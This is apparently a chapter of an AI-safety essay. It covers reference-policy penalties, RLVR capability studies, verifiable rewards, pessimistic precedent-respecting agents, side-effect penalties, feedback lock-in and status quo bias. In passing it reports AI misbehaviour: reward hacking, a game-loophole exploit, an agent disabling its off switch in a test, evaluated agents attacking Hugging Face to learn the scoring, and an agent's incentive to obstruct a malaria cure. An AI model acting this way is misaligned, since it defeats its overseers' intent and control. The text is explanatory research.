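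Resetting the reference after each stage of training weakens the penalty. One stage, if it runs to its optimum, multiplies an action's relative probability by $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is the reward. After $m$ such stages, each starting from the result of the one before, the factor is $e^{mr/b}$, the same as training once with $b/m$ in place of $b$. At $b = 0.1$, an action worth one extra point that people take one time in a million reaches a probability of 2.2% after one stage and 99.8% after a second. Although each stage stays close to its own reference, the total distance from human behavior has no limit.

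*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, with learned reward models, resets worked better than a penalty that weakened on an equivalent schedule. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near a region where the reward model has already proved good, which a weaker penalty does not ensure. This gives some support to moving in small steps, though the procedure does not require anyone to check that the last step was an improvement.

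Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. For each question, they allowed about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts and recorded whether the model solved it before training, after training, both or neither.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
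| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model they tested lost more questions than it gained. On a puzzle that asks how many legs a group of animals has, ProRL succeeded 28% of the time with a single attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. But ProRL kept a clear lead on three other kinds of puzzle when the models had the most attempts, so it did gain some abilities by this measure. Wu and colleagues caution that when a model makes thousands of attempts, even a grader that rarely accepts wrong answers can change which questions count as solved.

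A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a "new" solution here is one that was previously too rare to observe. A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1 in 2,700. The same number of samples from AlphaGo's model of human play would have had a 56% chance of including move 37, so this test would probably have counted the most famous superhuman move in Go as something the human model could already do.

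Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long, even if no single step is new. If a task has 100 independent steps, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time, while a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

Some large gains in reliability are possible under a strict limit on distance from the reference policy. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model answered 96% correctly with one attempt, up from 12% before training. With 2,048 attempts, the models from before and after training both reached 100%. If every puzzle had a 12% chance of being solved before training and a 96% chance after, the change would require only about 1.9 nats per answer. The limit becomes severe when good answers are rare under the reference policy. If a solution has ten steps and the reference policy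 gets each one right one time in ten, making the solution certain would require 23 nats, which is more than the budget under which the silent teacher went wrong.

### What the 2026 papers conclude

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model has learned nothing new. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, and the model made eight attempts at each problem. Even one success suggests a success rate of around 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model produces. On two difficult benchmarks, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%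 to 70.6%.

They then followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Chance would produce some changes in both directions, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 37% of the time. In a more convincing second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the difficult benchmarks.

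Their full method gives most weight to such problems. It matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but three of the changes were at most 0.4 points. The fourth was a rise from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems out of 30. On some benchmarks, the method had a lower pass@1 than ordinary training.

Other recent papers are similarly divided. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that, without outside exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the starting model contains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can take a model beyond its starting point.

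The largest reported expansion comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of invented programming puzzles. Before training, the model never fully solved any of them in 128 attempts at each. After training in stages on 742 examples, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The result shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar kind of solution, but because the puzzles share a structure, it is less informative about problems that have little in common.

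On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, and that staged tasks, outside examples or a focus on unsolved problems can take the model beyond those solutions. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the performance limit of the largest systems. They also don't support the idea that removing a KL penalty is enough to exceed that limit.

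### Keeping enough variety to improve

A system can only reinforce actions it tries. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) found that AlphaGo's search worked better with moves proposed by a network that imitated people than with moves proposed by a stronger network trained by self-play. They suggested that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

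But imitation can lose variety too. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that ordinary cloning can leave out actions the demonstrator takes, even though no method can reliably match the demonstrator's performance much better without rewards. Suppose a person uses a particular grip 5% of the time in some situation, and the data contain ten examples of that situation. There is a 60% chance that none of them shows the grip. If none does, a clone that copies the observed frequencies will never try it, and training that relies on the clone's own attempts cannot reveal whether it works.

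Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train the starting policy to reflect uncertainty about the demonstrator. If there are four possible grips with no prior preference among them, and one does not appear in ten examples, a simple version of this method would give it a probability of $1/14$, or about 7%. If that grip were still absent after 1,000 examples, its probability would drop to 0.1%. The policy therefore explores where there are few examples and copies people where there are many. They prove that this does not significantly reduce initial performance, and report better results after reinforcement learning on simulated and real robots.

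Cohen and colleagues worried about this same freedom in unfamiliar situations. Wagenmaker and colleagues want it because the robot receives a trustworthy reward when it tries something. The same starting policy could help a robot find a better grip or a chatbot find a flaw in its reward model.

Human corrections raise a similar problem. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robots in 24 training runs and could take over when they wished. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations. In the same states, the final trained policy's actions had estimated values at least as high as those of the human actions.

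Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different ways of doing the same task, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. Someone who prefers the right will offer corrections that suit their own approach but don't help a robot that has learned to use the left. Forcing the robot to copy them could mix two good strategies into a bad one. The gap therefore does not show that the robots had become better than people in general.

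Their method therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to explore. It adds a bonus for actions taken during a correction, which loses influence as people intervene less. On a real two-armed robot, it packed a bottle into a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while a method that also imitated the corrections but gave no bonus succeeded in none. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, take a related approach with flawed advice from a language model. Their agent learns from the advice which situations are promising, but starts with no preference among the actions available in each.

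These methods overcome imperfect guidance by using a task reward to measure whether they succeeded. A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor cannot overcome it this way if it cannot tell a bad correction from a warning about something it does not understand.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence that systems that began by imitating people can exceed the level they were shown now comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The earlier score is for the original 50 problems and the later one is for a corrected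 set of 43, but the corrections cannot explain so large a difference.

A high score on FrontierMath shows success on questions whose answers somebody already knew. OpenAI has since made a larger claim in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), releasing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the collection.

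If a good share of the manuscripts hold up, a model trained on human writing has produced mathematics that no person had written. This would be hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only repeat what people have shown them. It would not settle the dispute about RLVR, because a finished proof does not show how often the starting model would have found it or how far training moved the model from human writing.

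### Rewards that someone can check

In Go and formal proof, unlike most of what people want from AI, an outside check supplies the reward and stays correct however strange the behaviour becomes. The rules of Go determine who won the game containing AlphaGo's move 37 just as they do for any other game.

| Task | What supplies the reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules of the game | Nothing that affects who wins |
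| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Problems with known answers | Comparison with the answer | Bad reasoning that happens to end correctly |
| Programming | A set of tests | Mistakes the tests do not cover |
| Helping people | A model of human approval | Any gap between predicted approval and what people want |

With a reliable check, a system can search for very rare successes without being fooled by failures. Suppose it generates answers until the reward accepts one. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that are good, and $f$ the share of bad answers that the reward wrongly accepts. The chance that the accepted answer is good is

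$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If a reward wrongly accepts one in 1,000 bad answers ($f = 0.001$) and one answer in ten is good, an accepted answer is good 99% of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 is good, as rare as move 37 was among human moves, an accepted answer is good only 9% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require a reward that wrongly accepts only about one in a million bad answers. A perfect checker, with $f = 0$, accepts only good answers, however rare they are.

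Success in Go or formal proof does not show that extrapolating human approval is safe. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied were useful for choosing among common answers but misleading after strong optimisation. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem because its reward measured what its designers wanted, which was winning games by the rules.

Limiting how far a system can depart from human behavior reduces performance most where designers need the limit least. In Go, the limit excludes the best moves, and the reward has no error to guard against. When the reward is a model of approval, a very rare high-scoring answer is more likely to be a mistake, so excluding it usually loses less and may prevent harm. Some of the excluded answers are the most valuable ones, but designers cannot identify them from the learned reward alone.

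An exact check can still be incomplete. D-REX used a loophole to collect points in Q\*bert, and the game's score counted all of them. Checking a result also does not show how a system obtained it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), reports that OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

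In most practical tasks, people can check only some of the results. A delivery firm can measure arrival times and broken parcels, and these measurements could justify a route no driver has used. But it has no comparable measure of whether residents mind a robot passing their windows at night, so a route that saves time by disturbing them would pass all the firm's checks.

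## Whether precedent-respecting AI would freeze human conditions

One objection to an AI that avoids being the first to cause anything is that it would keep humanity in whatever condition it was in when the AI took over the work. Such an AI would avoid causing new kinds of disaster, but it would also avoid some of the changes people most want. History contains no world without malaria and none without involuntary suffering, so there is no record of how either would turn out, and people cannot test these changes the way a firm can try a new delivery route for a day.

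### From the precedent theorem to lock-in

The argument starts from Cohen and Hutter's result that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that makes an event happen for the first time. It runs as follows:

1. The end of malaria would be an unprecedented event.
2. The world-model behind the proof predicts zero reward after the event, whether it is a cure or a plague, so the guarantee covers both.
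3. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably not be the one to end malaria.
4. If such agents do most of the world's work and people do little, malaria will probably continue.

Cohen and Hutter prove only the general claim about the agent's own actions. They do not discuss cures. The conclusion about humanity is an inference that depends on how people would use such agents.

One of their corollaries, titled "Change is useless", adds to the worry. An ordinary agent might help to end malaria as a means to another goal, perhaps because healthy workers load more parcels. The corollary shows that, with the same probability as in the theorem, causing an unprecedented event has a worst-case value of zero for the pessimistic agent, so it cannot serve as a means to anything. This is reassuring if the event is a seizure of power, but it also removes a reason to bring about good events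 such as the end of malaria.

Suppose a pessimistic agent runs a campaign against malaria and earns 0.6 per step, while other familiar work would earn 0.5. Treating patients is also familiar, so the agent may do it for years. But if its top set includes the model in which reward stops when malaria ends, treating the last patient has a worst-case value of zero. The agent would switch to the other work and leave the last few cases untreated.

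### Who could still end malaria

The theorem makes an exception for the mentor, who can take the final step. In this example, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If it is confident that its mentor would finish the campaign and go on earning 0.6, it defers whenever a random number drawn between 0 and 2 is below 0.1. That happens on 5% of steps, so the mentor would end malaria after about 20 steps on average. Reward would then keep arriving, which would refute the model that predicted none.

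The delay could be much longer if the reward does not reflect how much people want the disease gone. If the other work also earned 0.6, the agent would see no advantage in deferring and would never ask.

Deferral also becomes rarer with time, so people have fewer chances to act through the agent. This is useful for preventing a catastrophe but a drawback when the goal is a cure. If the probability of deferring fell as $1/t$, the agent would defer less than once on average between its millionth and two-millionth steps.

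The agent may still ask its mentor when it expects the mentor to do much better, but it bases that expectation on the mentor's past choices. A mentor who has just had an original idea might therefore not get to try it. This too is an inference from how the agent works, and Cohen and Hutter do not discuss it.

People can also act without going through the agent. The theorem restricts only the agent's actions, so a laboratory could end malaria while pessimistic agents deliver its supplies. People have caused unprecedented events like this before, such as the eradication of smallpox.

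Whether people would keep trying new things depends on what they hand over to the AI. Suppose a hospital's doctors try ten new treatments a year, then give 90% of their cases to a pessimistic system. If they have new ideas at the same rate per case, they will try only one a year. If they spend the time saved on research, they may try more than ten. We can't use the theorem to predict which will happen.

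Some people consider this kind of inaction an advantage. The forum post *de emphasise alignment emphasise restraint* argues that aligning AI with somebody's intentions could let one set of values dominate the future and stifle moral change. It recommends restrained systems, whose goals don't give them a reason to affect as much of the world as they can. A restrained system would end fewer diseases on its own initiative, but it would leave people freer to decide what comes next. This is a good reply to the lock-in argument as long as the system does not hinder people when they act.

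The argument also assumes a very high $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ might let the agent finish the campaign, but it would also protect less against its causing a new disaster that takes about as long to describe, so a designer can't use $\beta$ to allow cures and forbid disasters.

### Preventing other people's changes

An agent that declines to end malaria does less damage than one that stops other people from ending it. The theorem restricts what the agent causes, but the model behind its proof predicts zero reward after such an event no matter who causes it, which could give the agent a reason to stop others from ending malaria.

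Suppose the agent delivers supplies to a laboratory that will end malaria in 100 steps. It earns 0.6 per step for punctual deliveries, and its discount factor is 0.99. If the reward stops when malaria ends, punctual delivery has a value of $0.6 \times (1-0.99^{100})$, or about 0.38. If late delivery would postpone the cure indefinitely and earn 0.5 per step, its worst-case value is 0.5. The agent's own policy would then be to deliver late.

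No theorem in the paper shows that an agent would behave like this, and the precedent theorem offers some protection. The first deliberate obstruction of a laboratory would also be unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent would have reason to avoid it. But the agent may not have enough computing power to recognise an ordinary late delivery as obstruction.

Research on side effects has tested a similar problem directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to make agents do a task without needless disruption, such as breaking a vase that stands in the shortest path across a room. At each step, the agent receives

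$$r(s_t, a_t) - \kappa\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\kappa$, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but will walk around the vase.

They compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

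In one test, set in a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way takes no extra time. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for a change that somebody else made. With that baseline, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of distance. The third measure was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to interfere. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone almost every time.

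Relative reachability, one of the distance measures used in these penalties, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. In the malaria case, suppose the world has ten possible states, all reachable at first, and four of them include malaria. Ending the disease would make those four permanently unreachable, so the distance would be 4/10, or 0.4.

| What happens | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
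|---|---|---|---|
| People end malaria and the agent lets them | 0.4 per step | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops people from ending malaria | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent ends malaria when nobody else would have | 0.4 per step | 0.4 per step | 0.4 once |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent avoids the penalty by stopping people from eradicating malaria. Both inaction baselines remove this incentive. But an agent with another reason to stop people would face no penalty for it, because keeping malaria leaves every state reachable and the measure counts only losses of reachability.

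A version that counts gains in reachability as well as losses would penalize the agent 0.4 for stopping people under either inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting both can hinder desirable change. Counting only losses leaves more room for improvement, but in another of their tests, doing so with the inaction baseline led the agent to disable its off switch, while counting both did not.

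All three baselines penalise the agent for ending malaria itself, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The pessimistic agent does not make this trade-off, because its worst-case value is zero however good the cure looks in its other models. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights learned from human feedback. If the malaria states had no weight, ending the disease would incur no penalty. But the weights would then have to be accurate for a world without malaria, and learned rewards already have this problem.

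The inaction baseline can also make an agent undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact was a departure from the baseline at every step. With some of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, a medical agent with this penalty might have a reason to let a patient fall ill again after treatment. In the vase test, the stepwise baseline prevented the agent from undoing its work because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

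Comparing each action with doing nothing can excuse harm that inaction would also cause. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define an equivalent for every task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also leaves the choice of baseline open, but says it should represent what happens by default, even when the default is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. On this view, ignoring malaria is not a side effect. That removes a reason to interfere with other people, but any reason to help them has to come from the agent's task.

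A different form of caution protects people's options instead of their present conditions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that pursue a main goal while keeping their ability to pursue others, in case the designer's stated goal is wrong. An agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one. Such an agent could make large changes as long as they closed off few options. For example, ending malaria while keeping the parasite in a secure freezer might barely reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

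Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments on small grids and chose the strength of each penalty using a performance measure the agent could not see. They say that calculating relative reachability exactly is impractical in more complex environments. The results are good evidence about which incentives each baseline creates, but not about how easily a designer could build such a penalty for an agent in a hospital.

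### Progress by small steps

People may be able to lead an agent gradually to a large change that nobody can demonstrate to it. For example, nobody has lived to 200, but a typical lifespan would double after 35 increases of 2%. People could live with each increase before deciding on the next, and each one would set a precedent for the agent.

With enough precedents, a pessimistic agent could begin to take further steps itself. Suppose it starts with half its weight on a model in which every step is safe. It divides the other half among models in which the first disaster comes at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on, with weights of 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, or $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$ for step $k$. Each safe step rules out one of these models. After $n$ safe steps, the weight on the model in which all steps are safe is

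$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The agent considers only this model once the model's weight exceeds $\beta$. People would have to lead the first 9 steps for an agent with $\beta = 0.9$, the first 99 with $\beta = 0.99$, and the first 999 with $\beta = 0.999$. After that, the agent will continue without them if each step raises its reward. A conservative agent could therefore eventually take part in changes that would have been unthinkable at the start.

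It could also take part in a disaster the same way. If step 10 is dangerous, the agent with $\beta = 0.9$ takes it after nine safe steps. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it raised its speed one unit at a time on a road where it crashes at speed 6, because five safe speeds are little evidence that the sixth is safe. Small steps help most when trouble appears gradually and people can still turn back.

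Some harms appear so gradually that nobody objects. Suppose the delivery firm sends 10% more robots past people's bedroom windows each year. Residents compare each year with the one before and accept the difference. After 25 years, nearly 11 times as many robots pass every night. Nobody ever asked the residents whether they would accept that many, and they might have refused immediately if the firm had proposed it at the start.

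Mistakes in judging the steps can add up too. If people misjudge the value of each step by 0.1 points, and the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the total error after 100 steps will typically be about 1 point. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total will be 10 points. Errors in the same direction are likely when the reward leaves something out, such as sleep, because every step then looks slightly better than it is.

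One safeguard is to compare the latest state with a much earlier one as well as with the previous one. The firm could ask residents every few years whether they would rather have the old street back. This works only if enough people remember the old street and the firm can still restore it. The comparison also has to remain advisory. If the firm always had to reject changes that made the street differ from the original, it would be back to using the starting-state baseline, which counts every lasting improvement as damage.

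### When people learn from the system they teach

Progress by small steps also relies on people judging each step for themselves, which becomes doubtful when they form their opinions partly by talking to the system that learns from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models pick up beliefs from their users, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from users who have become more confident in those beliefs. They predict that this loop will reduce the variety of people's views and may eventually lock in false beliefs.

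Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everybody's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI themselves. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the AI's. Beliefs fail to reach the truth if

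$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Each time a belief passes from people to the AI and back, the model multiplies the confidence attached to it by the quantity on the left. When that quantity is 0.9, the confidence shrinks with each trip, and new measurements correct any errors. At 1.1, 100 trips multiply the confidence by almost 14,000, and new measurements soon stop mattering. Beliefs settled on a false value in all 15 simulated runs at 1.1.

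Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet it. But this assumes that the AI adds up people's beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and beliefs would go wrong only if people trusted the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The theorem also doesn't show how far the final belief will be from the truth, and a large group's early measurements might already be nearly right.

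They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an adviser. In each round, the adviser read everyone's opinion on a topic and sent back a combined view. The simulated people took the adviser for an expert and revised their opinions. On all four topics, taken from an online debating forum, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

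This shows that the loop can produce agreement without new evidence, since the simulated people received none. It is weaker evidence about real people, who read other things and argue with one another. Qiu and colleagues say later simulations should include outside evidence. They also found that opinions became moderate more often with some language models than with others.

Their real-user evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts from these conversations and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

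Diversity in users' messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, as the hypothesis predicts, but in messages to GPT-3.5 it rose. Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. It did at all three switches they could test, and each change was statistically significant on the main measure. But when they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, only two of six measures showed a significant drop, and the main measure was not one of them ($p = 0.07$).

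Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version of the chatbot may differ from the old one in style and ability, which could change what people ask even if the new version had learned nothing from earlier users. The data also record only what people typed to a chatbot, and people can ask about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop but does not show that anyone's values have become locked in.

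None of these chatbots was designed to respect precedent, so any lock-in they cause would be separate from the argument about malaria. The loop could still undermine systems that stay close to a reference policy. If people have picked up habits from the system, a new reference policy that imitates people will partly imitate the system, and staying close to that policy will no longer tie the system to independent human judgement. Qiu and colleagues make the related criticism that current alignment methods treat human feedback as something the AI cannot influence, but they do not discuss reference policies.

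*ProgressGym* (2024) responds to the danger of lock-in by trying to teach AI systems how human values change. It provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models based on it. Its three tasks are to follow values as they change, predict moral progress, and manage the loop in which people and AI influence each other's values. Its baseline methods include extrapolating from past changes.

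This applies reward extrapolation to morality, with much less evidence than a ranking of Atari games provides. A historical test can check whether a system predicted how values changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. A widely used system that acts on its predictions may also help make them come true.

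## Whether the present state of things deserves extra weight

An AI that keeps human conditions as they are does harm only if it prevents an improvement. People may misjudge which changes would be improvements because they tend to favour what they already have.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. A system that learned from either group would infer that customers prefer the service they already have.

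Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Some preferences for the status quo are sensible. A customer who has already bought a generator has a good reason to keep the cheaper service. Bostrom and Ord therefore looked for a way to distinguish the bias from a sensible preference.

### Two tests for bias

The reversal test starts with someone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. A quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at such a peak by chance, so they need to explain why this one is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

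Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons that might justify favoring the present state. Evolution may already have produced the best level of a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The transition may cost too much, which might justify the United States in not adopting the metric system. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Finally, a large change might replace existing people with different people instead of benefiting them.

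They argue that none of these explanations justifies rejecting a safe way of raising intelligence, but they don't think the test always favours change. For example, if everyone became four inches taller, people would have to adapt clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to lifespan. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but it did not want shorter lives either. They reply that the council needs a convincing argument for the present maximum lifespan if it thinks both a longer and a shorter one would be worse.

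The double reversal test is a thought experiment in which a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe, permanent therapy that raises intelligence by the same amount, so people take it and stay as they were. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Almost nobody would put more poison in the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for taking it even when there is no poison.

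They argue that this test already accounts for all four explanations, because anyone who rejects adding more poison has weighed the costs and risks of the higher level. This is right if the therapy is known to be safe from the start, as they assume. With a real therapy, the people in the story would know more than we do, because they would have used it for years before the poison disappeared. Someone could therefore refuse an untested therapy today and also refuse to add poison in the story, without contradiction.

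### Applying the tests to permanent bliss

The philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Under his proposal, people would still feel better at some moments than at others, so their feelings could still guide them, but even their worst moments would be better than the best moments of life today. Suppose scientists could make this change safely and permanently. People with unusually happy temperaments provide a partial precedent, but no society has lived this way.

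The reversal test gives the proposal some support. Few people would want everyone to become slightly less happy permanently, so anyone who opposes a slight rise has to explain why our present average is best. Evolution is a poor explanation because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, the traits that help people pass on their genes don't always make their lives go well.

But Pearce proposes a very large rise, and Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less definite about large changes. The test can show which direction is better without showing how far to go. Suppose average mood is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and life goes best at 65, perhaps because happier people would care too little about one another's misfortunes. If life gets one point worse for every point of distance from 65, a rise from 40 to 41 is an improvement, but a rise to 100 leaves people 10 points worse off than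 now.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a repeated version of the double reversal test, in which each of a series of poisonings leads to a permanent therapy. In the mood example, if each therapy adds 5 points, the average reaches 100 after 12 rounds. An opponent of bliss has to say in which round people should start preserving the poison. In this example they should start in the sixth, but nobody living through it would know that, and each round would look much like the one before. The residents who accepted 10% more delivery robots every year had the same difficulty.

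### Surveys about the experience machine

One common objection to bliss is that people want more from life than good feelings. Robert Nozick argued for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that they care about actually doing things as well as how their lives feel. Pearce's proposal doesn't require a machine, so the objection is weaker against it, but people living in bliss might still lose some of what Nozick thought they valued.

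Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they know. He told 72 American students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. He divided them into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about their real lives.

| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose to leave the machine |
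|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all else, nearly everyone should have left, even for prison. De Brigard instead attributed the results to status quo bias. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions risk aversion as an influence on people's choices.

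The groups were small. With 24 students, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 72%. Leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the students knew, so the scenario doesn't exactly reverse Nozick's case. Someone who would rather keep their friends than become a rich artist in Monaco isn't obviously biased toward the present state of things.

Dan Weijers later tried to remove the status quo from the choice by describing a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris now had to choose one for the rest of his life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine, while 16% of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original one. But Weijers also changed other things, such as having participants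 choose for somebody else, and people may be more willing to recommend a pleasant illusion than to accept one.

These surveys show that people care about reality less than Nozick's case suggests, but not that they don't care at all. In Weijers's survey, 84% chose reality when it was the status quo, and in de Brigard's neutral version, where it wasn't, 54% did. If the samples were comparable, roughly 30% of people would follow the status quo, 54% would choose reality either way, and 16% would choose the machine either way. On these figures, a designer who treated every refusal of the machine as bias would be wrong about most of them.

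### Valuing what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended some preference for the present in *Rescuing conservatism*. (He is not the Cohen who designed the pessimistic agent.) He held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something more valuable. One reason is that the replacement would not be that particular thing. Another is that the thing may have a special relation to us, as a wedding dress does to the person who wore it. He also thought people should accept some things as given.

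*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first reason with a case in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the rare material to make a slightly better statue. On G. A. Cohen's view, he should keep *David*. Someone who would destroy it values beauty but treats the statue as a mere container for that beauty.

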